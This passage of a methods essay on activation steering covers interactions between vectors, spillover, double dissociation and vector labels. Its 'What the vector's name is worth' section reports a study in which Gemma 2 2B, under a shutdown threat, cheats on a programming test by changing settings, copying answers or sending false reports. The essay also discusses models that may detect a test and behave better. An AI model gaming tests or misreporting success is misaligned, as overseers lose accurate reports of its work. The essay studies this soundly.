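Averaging over prompts with different baselines can also create a spurious interaction, even on the log-odds scale. Suppose half the prompts have a baseline of 5% and half have one of 95%, and each vector adds 3 to the log-odds on every prompt. The average rate rises from 50% to 76% with one vector and to 98% with both, but adding the two vectors' effects on the log-odds of the average rate gives only 91%. Giving each prompt its own baseline avoids this error too.

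Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single effect, because its estimate includes noise from four conditions. In the example with rates of 50% and 80%, with 190 runs per condition, any combined rate from about 89% to 98% would be consistent with no interaction. Reversing the sign of one vector helps a little, because the two vectors then push in opposite directions and the predicted combined rate returns to 50%, where log-odds are easiest to estimate.

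### Right angles, spillover and additivity

Researchers who call two vectors independent may mean any of three properties, none of which implies another: the vectors are at right angles; there is no spillover, so each vector changes its own target behaviour but not the other's; or the vectors' effects add, so the interaction is zero.

In the log-odds model, spillover depends on each behaviour's readout weights, not on the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the calm vector is (1, 0) and the politeness vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If the readout weights are (0.8, −0.6) for calm and (0, 1) for politeness, each vector raises the log-odds of its own behaviour by 0.8 and leaves the other's unchanged. With some other weights, even vectors at right angles would spill over.

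*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports spillover between vectors at right angles to each other. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Without steering, the trained model showed neither habit. Steering it with a vector for one habit also produced the other, at peak rates of 60%, 90% and 70% for the three characters. After the researchers removed from each vector its component along the other habit's direction, the peaks were 70%, 80% and 60%. The same steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

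These are the best rates from a sweep over layers and doses, and each is probably based on only ten answers, so the differences between them mean little. But rates of 60% or more are far above the control's rate of zero. The simplest explanation is that steering towards one habit makes the model take on the whole character.

Spillover therefore doesn't show that two behaviours share a construct. Another of the characters likes owls and acacia trees, and only the documents connect those preferences. In the calm experiment, a calm vector might evoke a kind of character who is also law-abiding, and projecting out a "law-abiding" direction might not prevent this. Comparing the vector with a prompt wouldn't reveal the problem either, because prompts can produce the same spillover. When Hahm and colleagues told the trained model to show one habit, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers.

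Steering vectors can also affect traits other than their targets and still have additive effects. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the persona-vectors pipeline to build vectors for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B. One of its tests is a full factorial experiment with an additional measure. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100.

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
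|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Neither vector affected the other's trait, and each worked almost as well in combination as alone. The nervous vector also raised carelessness, and the effects on carelessness added exactly in points (2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7 = 11.2). If the scores are treated as percentages and the effects are added in log-odds, the predicted score is 12.9. On that scale the observed 11.2 is a slight negative interaction, though the gap is small enough to be noise.

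The scale also changes how serious the spillover looks. At double the dose, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. Feng and colleagues note that the side effect is only 18% of the main effect in points, but in log-odds it is about 38%, because carelessness started so close to zero.

Another of their tests suggests that effects can fail to add even without spillover. They held an "outgoing" vector at a fixed dose and varied a "compassionate" one, at five neighbouring layers with three runs per condition. Extraversion never moved by more than 1.2 points, which they take as evidence of causal independence. But this test can't show an interaction, because they never varied the compassionate vector with the outgoing one switched off. Their single-vector results include that condition. Subtracting one unit of the compassionate vector lowered agreeableness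 by 19 points without the outgoing vector (from 90.8 to 71.8), but by only 5.7 points with it (from 91.0 to 85.3). The outgoing vector alone left agreeableness unchanged, yet it seems to have weakened the effect of the subtraction. This comparison only hints at an interaction, since it spans two separate experiments.

Additive effects are also weak evidence that there are two constructs. If calm and politeness were the same direction under two names, adding both vectors would double the dose. On the log-odds scale, doubling the dose doubles the effect, so the interaction would be zero, just as it would be for two constructs with separate effects.

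### Double dissociation

Researchers need to measure a second behaviour to tell whether they are studying one construct or two. Newsome and colleagues' MT lesion impaired judgements of motion but not of a grating's orientation, which is a single dissociation. One general ability could still serve both tasks, with the motion task needing more of it. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain area impairs one task and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse.

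Vector A should change behaviour 1 but not behaviour 2, and vector B should change behaviour 2 but not behaviour 1. For the calm experiment, the researcher could add a task in which the model reviews bad code, and count how often it softens its criticism. A clear double dissociation might produce the following changes in log-odds, which are invented for illustration.

| Vector | Rule-breaking | Softened criticism |
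|---|---|---|
| Calm | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Politeness | 0.0 | +1.2 |

Suppose both vectors worked by changing a single quantity, such as caution. The calm vector changes rule-breaking but not softening, so rule-breaking must be sensitive to caution and softening must be nearly insensitive to it. The politeness vector could then change softening only by changing caution a great deal, which should change rule-breaking even more. Since the politeness vector doesn't change rule-breaking, a single quantity can't explain both results.

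An exception could occur if the two vectors push caution in opposite directions and each behaviour can move only one way because a floor or ceiling blocks the other direction. The researcher can rule this out by choosing tasks on which both behaviours start near 50%, and by both adding and subtracting each vector.

A double dissociation includes some of its own positive controls. The politeness vector's effect on softening shows that the softening measure can detect a change, so the calm vector's failure to change softening is informative. The calm vector's effect on rule-breaking shows that its dose was large enough to change behaviour. The design still depends on two null results, and each needs enough runs and an equivalence margin set in advance. Both nulls matter because side effects can be asymmetric, with one vector changing the behaviour the other targets but not the reverse.

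Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) applied this logic to sycophancy, which most steering studies treat as a single construct. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they separated sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, built a difference-of-means direction for each, and steered along these directions in several models. They report that they could raise or lower each behaviour without affecting the other two, and that this held across model families and sizes.

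The separation of the two kinds of agreement is the most informative result. A model may write "You're right" either to flatter a mistaken user or to agree with a correct one, so a vector that only made agreeable words likelier should increase both behaviours. Separate directions for praise and agreement are less surprising because the two are worded differently. The claim that all three behaviours are independent depends on six null results, one for each vector's effect on each of the other two behaviours, and the tests can't rule out side effects too small for them to detect. If the claim holds, a single sycophancy score can't show which behaviour a vector changed, and a vector built from mixed examples combines directions that are separate in the model.

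### What happens when two vectors run together

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits (171 pairs). They added both vectors at layer 20, each at the highest dose from their single-trait sweeps, and compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. A pair was dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20, and destructive if both lost more than 20. The table divides the pairs by whether each trait had been natural or steerable when tested alone.

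| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, and that two vectors can severely weaken each other's effects only when both push the model away from its defaults. The categories are rough, since two traits whose scores each fall from 90 to 60 meet the definitions of both dominant and destructive.

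The audit also can't show whether destructive pairs failed because the traits conflict or because the combined dose was too large. These pairs included evil with sarcastic, angry with evil, and evil with sycophantic. Anger and evil are hardly opposites, so it is odd that they cancel. The vectors in destructive pairs also had a higher mean cosine similarity (0.24) than those in constructive (0.13) or dominant (−0.02) pairs. Vectors that point in similar directions add up to a longer combined vector, and each was already at its maximum dose. An overdose alone wouldn't explain why natural traits were spared, unless their vectors were shorter or did less damage. The study ran each pair once and used no random vectors. Steering with one trait's vector plus a random vector as long as the other's would show how much of the loss comes from size.

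The lower dose may also explain why PERSONA's two vectors combined so cleanly. Feng and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 instead of 2.5, and chose two vectors nearly at right angles.

Writing styles combine badly too. Subbiah and colleagues tuned style vectors one at a time, then applied them in pairs using five methods. The table shows the average loss in style score compared with steering for one style, and the coherence of the text, both on scales from 0 to 100.

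| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: loss | Qwen2.5 7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: loss | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

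Every method lost at least 15 points. The methods that add both vectors at full strength also produced the least coherent text in both models, which may be why their style scores fell. Averaging unit vectors kept the text coherent, but at a fixed overall strength each vector gets a smaller share as more are added. With four styles at once, most methods expressed the styles weakly or not at all on the realistic writing tasks. These results don't show that the styles themselves are incompatible.

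Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, propose an explanation for such failures. They train one probe per personality trait, each at its own layer, and steer with the probes' weights. The probes are trained on unsteered activations, but steering at an earlier layer shifts the activations that reach later layers, so a later probe's direction may no longer match its trait.

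Their remedy is to train the probes in order, each on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. In Llama 3 8B, this moved the model towards high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism together, while a plain chain of probes made the text collapse before the traits had moved much. The answers were at most 20 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks. The remedy also has a drawback for experimenters, because training a vector to work the same way whatever came before it removes some of its interaction with the earlier vectors, which is what the experiment was meant to measure.

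### Choices that create or hide an interaction

Two vectors of equal length at right angles sum to a vector 1.41 times as long as either one. Adding both at full dose therefore causes more general disruption than adding either alone, and the extra disruption can look like an interaction. Holding the total length fixed creates the opposite problem, because each vector then gets a smaller dose in the combined condition. The table uses the earlier example, with a 50% baseline and 80% under each vector, and gives the combined rate if the effects add perfectly.

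| Combined condition | Dose of each vector | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both at full dose | 1 | 94% |
| Total length held fixed | 0.71 | 88% |
| Average of the two vectors | 0.5 | 80% |

In the last row, a researcher would see 80% with A, with B and with both, and could easily conclude that the two vectors act on the same thing.

A better design keeps both the doses and the total size constant by substituting a random vector whenever A or B is absent. The A-alone condition gets A plus a random vector the same length as B, the B-alone condition gets B plus a random vector the same length as A, and the baseline gets both random vectors. Using vectors for unrelated concepts instead of random ones would be a stricter control. The researcher should also run a baseline with no added vectors, to measure the effect of the random vectors alone, and report coherence in every condition.

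Vectors that overlap also change each other's dose. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the lengths and overlap of steering vectors in Llama 3.2 3B. For personality traits, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and which trait had the longest changed from layer to layer, so equal coefficients give unequal doses. For tones of voice, the cosine similarity between pairs ranged from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic). Adding one unit each of the casual and empathetic directions therefore moves the activations 1.46 units along each, while doing the same with concise and expert moves them only 0.55.

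PERSONA's vectors for calm and dependable in Qwen2.5-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.75, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a stereotype in the training text. In a factorial experiment with equal doses of the two vectors, the combined condition would therefore move the activations 1.75 times as far along the calm direction as the calm vector alone does.

Ghasemi and colleagues avoid unequal sizes by rotating the activations towards a combined target instead of adding vectors, which leaves the length of the activations unchanged. Rotation balanced several traits better than addition did. But it is a poor choice for measuring whether effects add, because the method adjusts its strength at every token and because, in a rotation of fixed size, turning further towards one trait means turning less towards another.

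Another common remedy is to remove the overlap by projecting one vector out of the other, but this changes what the second vector represents. Suppose the calm vector lowers the log-odds of rule-breaking by 1, the politeness vector lowers them by 0.4, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. After the calm component is removed, the politeness vector changes the log-odds by −0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, so it now encourages rule-breaking. No set of polite texts produced this leftover direction, so the researcher would need a new manipulation check before calling it politeness.

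The researcher can check whether the combined condition contains the intended amounts of calm and politeness by scoring both constructs in all four conditions. No rule based on the vectors' angles or lengths guarantees those amounts. If the calm score is much higher with both vectors than with the calm vector alone, the coefficients need adjusting before the researcher analyzes rule-breaking.

The researcher must also choose where to add the vectors. Results are easier to interpret when both are added at the same layer, because the vectors simply sum. If calm is added at layer 15 and politeness at layer 20, the layers in between process the calm vector first. The politeness vector is then added to activations that calm has already changed, so an interaction may appear that has nothing to do with the constructs. Using separate layers can also hide a real interaction. If the model combines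 calm and politeness at layer 17, a politeness vector added at layer 20 cannot affect that step.

To see whether the shift matters, the researcher can rebuild the politeness vector while the calm vector is active and compare it with the original. They can also swap the layers of the two vectors. If an interaction appears in one order but not the other, it probably comes from the placement. In either arrangement, they should repeat the side questions with both vectors active, because a sum can do something that neither vector does alone, as when the sum of Hewitt's two vectors steered for a third task.

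## What a successful steering result shows about the construct

Suppose the calm experiment works. Rule-breaking falls smoothly from 50% of tasks to 25% as the dose of the calm vector rises, and nearly every output stays coherent. Random vectors and a politeness vector change little, and the steered model still solves the tasks that have an honest solution. The researcher could make any of four claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

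| Claim | Evidence needed beyond this result |
|---|---|
| Adding the vector lowers rule-breaking | None, for this model and these tasks |
| The vector represents calm | Vectors from very different calm texts do the same, and they change other behaviour that calm predicts and its rivals don't |
| The model relies on calm when nobody steers it | Removing the direction changes behaviour, natural-sized doses work, and later layers treat the edited value like a natural one |
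| Differences in calm explain why the model breaks the rule on some tasks and not others | The direction's natural level predicts rule-breaking on new kinds of task, and varies enough to account for the differences |

A direction can pass the tests for reliance even if the researcher has mislabeled it. For example, the model might rely on a direction that represents caution but that the researcher has labeled "calm".

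### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath give a geometric argument for their claim that many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. For example, a layer might have only three activations, and the model might score the possible next tokens using just the first two. Adding (1, 2, 0) would then have the same effect on the output as adding (1, 2, 5), although the cosine similarity between these vectors is only 0.41.

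The general argument uses a table J with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every activation. Each entry gives the change in that token's score for a small rise in that activation. For a small dose α of a vector v,

new scores ≈ old scores + α × Jv

If some direction v₀ has no effect on any score, then Jv₀ = 0, and J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector therefore leaves the scores unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Testing more prompts won't distinguish these vectors if v₀ has no effect on any of the prompts.

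The argument depends on how many directions are silent, and the evidence on this is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably. They found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B, and treated the rest as silent. But pushing along a direction could have a large effect even if activations rarely vary along it, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between variation and effect. Also, if they recorded one list of activations per prompt, the activations could vary along at most 199 directions, so most directions in any model of this size would have looked silent.

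They also tested the idea on behaviour. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they built a steering vector from the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer. They then repeated the steering with a random orthogonal direction added to the vector, and compared classifiers' trait scores for the two sets of answers. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the threshold of 0.2 they had set for a negligible difference.

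This is close to the usual finding that random vectors do little. The test kept the original vector at full strength, so it shows that a vector can contain a large irrelevant component without losing its effect, but not that the useful component could point in any direction. In the linear argument, all the equivalent vectors share the component that changes the output.

In a harder test, they compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This agreement is striking if both vectors changed the trait a lot, but two vectors that barely changed it would also produce similar scores.

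Vectors that were equivalent for a classifier that scores politeness were far from equivalent in their effect on next-token scores, which measure what the model is likely to write. In Qwen, adding a random direction as long as the steering vector moved these scores by 85% to 105% as much as the steering itself had, and in Llama by 54% to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath count it as support that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further still. But two vectors of equal length at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart, while adding the random direction moves the vector by only one length. If distance alone determined the effect, adding the random direction would move the scores 0.71 times as much as replacing the vector, and the five ratios in Qwen ran from 0.67 to 0.73.

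Venkatesh and Kurapath note that they tested only two models at their middle layers, and that the proof holds only where the model responds roughly linearly to steering. They also leave open whether extra assumptions, such as sparsity, could single out one vector. A researcher can already narrow the choice by recording activations on ordinary text. If calm and agitated texts differ along v and not along v₀, then v + v₀ is a poor candidate for how the model represents calm, even if it steers as well as v.

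### Does later computation use the edited value?

Suppose someone keeping a running total of 5 comes to believe it is 8. If you ask them to add 2, they say 10, and if you ask them to double it, they say 16. Someone who had merely agreed to say 10 would say 10 both times. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* uses the same logic to test whether an edit changes a model's internal state or only its answer.

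The researchers retrained models with seven billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they flipped its value in the activations without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the flipped state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time.

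The researchers ran two more tests to check that the edit had supplied a state instead of an answer. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match. They also copied in activations from a run where the flipped bit had really occurred and a conflicting state had come next. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of these cases and the copied run's continuation in 20%. The main result also held in a second family of models.

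They then steered the retrained model with a function vector, a steering vector built by averaging the outputs of the few attention heads that matter most for a task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations that held the bit. Someone who looked only at the answers could easily have concluded that both methods changed the same state.

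Most steering experiments have no known rule like this to test against, so the researchers tried a weaker test on two ordinary models. They steered Qwen2.5 7B to turn verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English into Spanish. Each model does its task when the prompt contains ten correct examples, but not when the answers in those examples are shuffled. As a reference, the researchers ran the shuffled prompt and replaced the last token's activations at the steered layer and every later layer with those from the correct prompt. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the gains from other interventions as a share of the gain from this replacement.

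| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the correct prompt, at the steered layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steering vector at its working dose | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Vector for a different task, same size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The working dose was 77 times the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so the vectors worked without recreating what the correct prompt does to the last token at the steered layer. In Qwen, the effect also wasn't specific to the task. The researchers tested one task and steered one layer per model, which they picked because steering worked well there. They changed only the last token, but the state that a correct prompt produces may be spread over several tokens or layers.

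Both tests apply to the calm experiment. The researcher can measure how far apart calm and agitated runs lie along the vector during programming tasks, then check whether steering by that distance lowers rule-breaking. An effect that appears only at several times that distance is weak evidence that the model normally uses calm this way. The researcher can also test a situation where calm should have a different consequence. If calm works by making the model less hasty, the vector should lower rule-breaking and also slow the model's response to a real emergency. A vector that only discourages editing test files would not slow that response.

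### Steering without a readable answer

A probe can't establish what a vector does. Some directions that a probe reads well don't steer the model, and Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found vectors that steer it although a readout detects nothing.

Nadaf built difference-of-means function vectors for 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. He read out answers with the logit lens, which takes activations from an earlier layer and converts them into token probabilities the way the model normally converts its final-layer activations. A task counted as decodable if the right answer was among the ten likeliest tokens in more than 10% of unsteered cases at the best layer. It counted as steerable if the vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time.

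Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 only steerable, 3 only decodable and 1 neither. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added at layer 4 made the model name the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found it in at most 6% of cases.

As a stronger readout, Nadaf trained small neural networks to read the missing answers, and trained a second set on shuffled answers as a control. The first set recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. The control mattered when the task was to name an object's colour. The networks scored 82% to 88% on this task, but the control networks scored as well or better because so few colours were possible.

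These results are weaker evidence about psychological constructs than they seem. The readout tested for the answer, "Paris", before any steering, but the vector may supply the task, "name the capital", from which later layers can work out "Paris". A probe trained to recognise the task might have detected it easily. Similarly, a probe at the steered layer might find no sign that the model will leave the tests alone, even though the calm vector will make it do so. Probing for calm is a better check on the vector than probing for the behaviour.

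The logit lens also gave different results across models after steering. In the instruction-trained Mistral model, steering for object colour raised the share of readable answers from 1% to 92%. On the steerable-only tasks in Llama and Gemma, steering worked but the lens still found almost nothing. An account of how a vector works in one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### What the vector's name is worth

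An unreviewed online study of Gemma 2 2B is a good test of how much to trust a vector's label. The model was on the last of eight attempts at a programming test it couldn't pass, faced a threat of shutdown, and had a way to fake success. The experimenter steered it with a "calm and confident" vector built from paired stories about calm or confident protagonists and desperate or anxious ones. The table shows how often the model cheated, usually over 50 runs per condition.

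| Way to cheat | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Send a false report to a server | not tested | 56% | 43% |

In the first scenario the vector raised cheating, though one might expect a calm model to cheat less. We can explain the increase afterwards by saying that a confident model might feel entitled to cut corners. If cheating had fallen, we could have said that a calm model doesn't panic. The vector's name is compatible with both results, so it didn't predict either.

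With 50 runs per condition, the rise from 26% to 44% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09), while the fall to 4% probably isn't (p ≈ 0.005). In the second scenario, adding and subtracting the vector both reduced cheating, which looks more like a general disruption of the model than an effect of calm. A language model scored the runs, and a second one agreed with it only moderately about which runs involved cheating.

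The calm vector alone hardly changed cheating in the first scenario, where rates ranged from 22% to 33%. "Confident" might therefore be the better name, except that the two vectors were hard to tell apart. Their cosine similarity was 0.11 when the experimenter built them from 100 handwritten pairs of stories, but 0.88 with 500 pairs written by a language model. The experimenter suspects that both had become a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, so "cheerful" may fit as well as either original name.

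Steering with one vector can shift a model's activations along another, even when the two are orthogonal. The experimenter built an "authorisation" vector from stories about agents who did or didn't have permission, then removed its overlap with the calm vector. In most scenarios, adding the authorisation vector raised cheating and subtracting it lowered cheating. But steering with it also shifted the activations of the resulting answers along the calm and confident directions, by nearly half as much as along the authorisation direction.

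Researchers name a steering vector after the contrast they intended between the texts used to build it. The name becomes informative when it leads to a correct prediction that a rival name doesn't, on a measure chosen before the experiment. Researchers can check this by giving judges steered answers to unrelated questions and a dozen candidate names, without saying which name they used. If the judges choose "cheerful" as often as "calm" for a "calm" vector, the paper should describe the vector by how it was made, as the difference between calm and agitated stories.

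### Whose calm?

The stories in the Gemma 2 study were about other people, so the vector may represent calm in anyone in the text, whether the user, a character or the assistant whose lines the model is writing. The researcher can test this with conversations that cover all four combinations of a calm or agitated user and a calm or agitated assistant. If the activations lie further along the calm direction whenever the user is calm, whatever the assistant's state, the vector is a poor measure of the assistant's calm.

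Even if a vector tracks the assistant, the assistant is itself a role the model plays. In these scenarios it has a name and a job and faces a threat, and Hahm and colleagues found with invented characters that steering towards one habit can bring out a whole character. It is therefore safest to limit the claim to Gemma 2 2B playing this assistant. To extend it to the model in general, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with other roles, including ones with no backstory, and show that the vector has much the same effect in each.

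### Explaining differences between unsteered runs

Even if the model relies on calm, calm may explain little about why it breaks the rule on some tasks and not others, because the natural level of calm may hardly vary. Steering estimates the slope, but the calculation also requires the natural difference in calm between tasks. Suppose one centroid unit of calm lowers the log-odds of rule-breaking by 1.2, and calm is 0.3 units lower in tasks with a hostile user than in tasks with a friendly one. Calm then predicts a difference of 0.36 in log-odds, enough to raise rule-breaking from 50% to 59%. If the model actually breaks the rule in 50% of the friendly tasks and 82% of the hostile ones, the difference is 1.5 in log-odds, and calm accounts for about a quarter of it.

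The calculation assumes that the slope measured with large doses also holds for small natural differences. The researcher also needs to check that the direction predicts behaviour for the right reason. In the Gemma 2 study, the experimenter trained probes to predict from the end of the prompt whether the model would cheat. On new runs from the training conditions, a probe ranked a cheating run above an honest one 80% to 90% of the time. When the experimenter left a condition out of training, the figure for that condition was 49% to 52%, which is chance. The probes had probably learnt to recognise the conditions in which cheating was common. A calm direction could correlate with rule-breaking for the same reason, so the researcher should test the prediction on kinds of task not used to fit it.

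### Models that report the steering

A steered model may react to the experiment itself, much as human participants do when they guess the hypothesis. The model can't read a steering vector as it reads an instruction, but it may be able to detect that something has changed.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, added a concept vector on some trials, and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 and some other models sometimes said yes and named the concept, such as "all caps". Opus 4.1 could report the injection before it had written anything that revealed the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a similar prompt, doesn't accept a reply that only claims to detect the object itself, because the question is about a thought.

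Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither reported one in any unsteered control (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But the models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% of Qwen's answers and 13% of Llama's at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

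Part of the apparent detection was a tendency to say yes. At many layers, a steered model answered yes as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at layer 30, where the two questions gave clearly different results, Qwen at a high dose answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often than either when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so some detection seems to remain. The rates also exclude incoherent answers, and Lederman and Mahowald accepted doses at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent at some layers, so the remaining answers may be an unusual sample.

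A "no" isn't conclusive either. When the models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" read from their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without steering, but later layers lowered those odds.

In the calm experiment, a model that detects interference may suspect a test and behave better, so rule-breaking would fall for a reason unrelated to calm. The models in these studies mostly couldn't even name the concept, so they are unlikely to infer the hypothesis from the vector. They are more likely to react to the interference itself. Control vectors can test for that if the model detects them as often as it detects the calm vector.

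Vectors of equal length aren't necessarily equally easy for the model to detect, so the researcher should ask the model whether it detects an injection, in separate runs under each vector and at the doses used in the experiment. Models probably notice injections less often than they did in these studies, where they were told that an injection was likely. The researcher can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks that something feels odd.

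### The other half of the contrast

The concept vectors in these experiments also depend on words unrelated to the concept. To make a vector for "bread", the researcher records the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for, say, 100 other words. A critic writing online asks what would happen with a different 100. If the model's reports changed, they would be partly an artefact of the baseline words. If they didn't change, all the vectors that worked would have something in common, and the reports might depend on that instead of on bread. The critic couldn't test this because the small Qwen model available did not detect the vectors.

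The choice of baseline words probably matters little if they are picked at random. Averaging shrinks the variation, so two averages over 100 random words typically differ by about 14% of the distance between a single word and the overall average. Changing the kind of word matters more, since subtracting a baseline of emotions would leave a different "bread" vector than subtracting a baseline of kitchen objects.

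Contrasting the same calm texts with agitated, sad or neutral ones gives three different steering vectors, and steering with each tests a slightly different question. If only the vector from the agitated contrast lowers rule-breaking, the effect may come from removing agitation, in which case adding calm would not lower rule-breaking in a model that was never agitated.

### What several results can support together

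These objections each apply to a single vector, so a conclusion supported by several vectors can still hold. Suppose a calm vector has a 30% chance of lowering rule-breaking through some flaw, even though calm has no effect. If three vectors have unrelated flaws, the chance that all three lower rule-breaking this way is 0.3³, or about 3%. The evidence would be strong even though nobody could say which vector was the right one. Non-identifiability prevents researchers from claiming that calm is exactly one list of 4,096 numbers, but they can still claim that calm lowers rule-breaking if the part of the vectors that produces the effect represents calm.

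The calculation fails if the flaws are related. Suppose half of the 30% comes from a flaw that every vector shares, such as calm people in the training text also being law-abiding. The chance that all three mislead is then about 15%, and adding a hundred more vectors of the same kind would barely lower it. Varying the method therefore helps more than adding vectors. For calm, the researcher could build one vector from instructions, another from situations that would calm anyone and a third from texts in another language, then add an ablation and a calming prompt. Testing several models also helps, though less than it seems to, because developers train them on similar text, so they probably share its stereotypes.

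Varying the steering strength adds a different kind of evidence. A flaw in the experiment can also produce an effect that changes with strength, but that effect has to be the right size. If natural differences in calm predict how much rule-breaking varies between unsteered tasks, and steering calm by the same amount changes rule-breaking by as much, a rival explanation has to account for the size of both differences.

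The flipped-bit experiment shows how strong such a case can be. Any one of its results has another explanation, but it is hard to find one that fits them all. The researchers could build this case because they knew the rule for updating the state and could work out what every edit should do. Nobody has a comparable rule for calm, so a psychologist of language models has to write down in advance what calm should change, in which situations and by roughly how much. The more specific these predictions are, the fewer rival constructs will also fit them.
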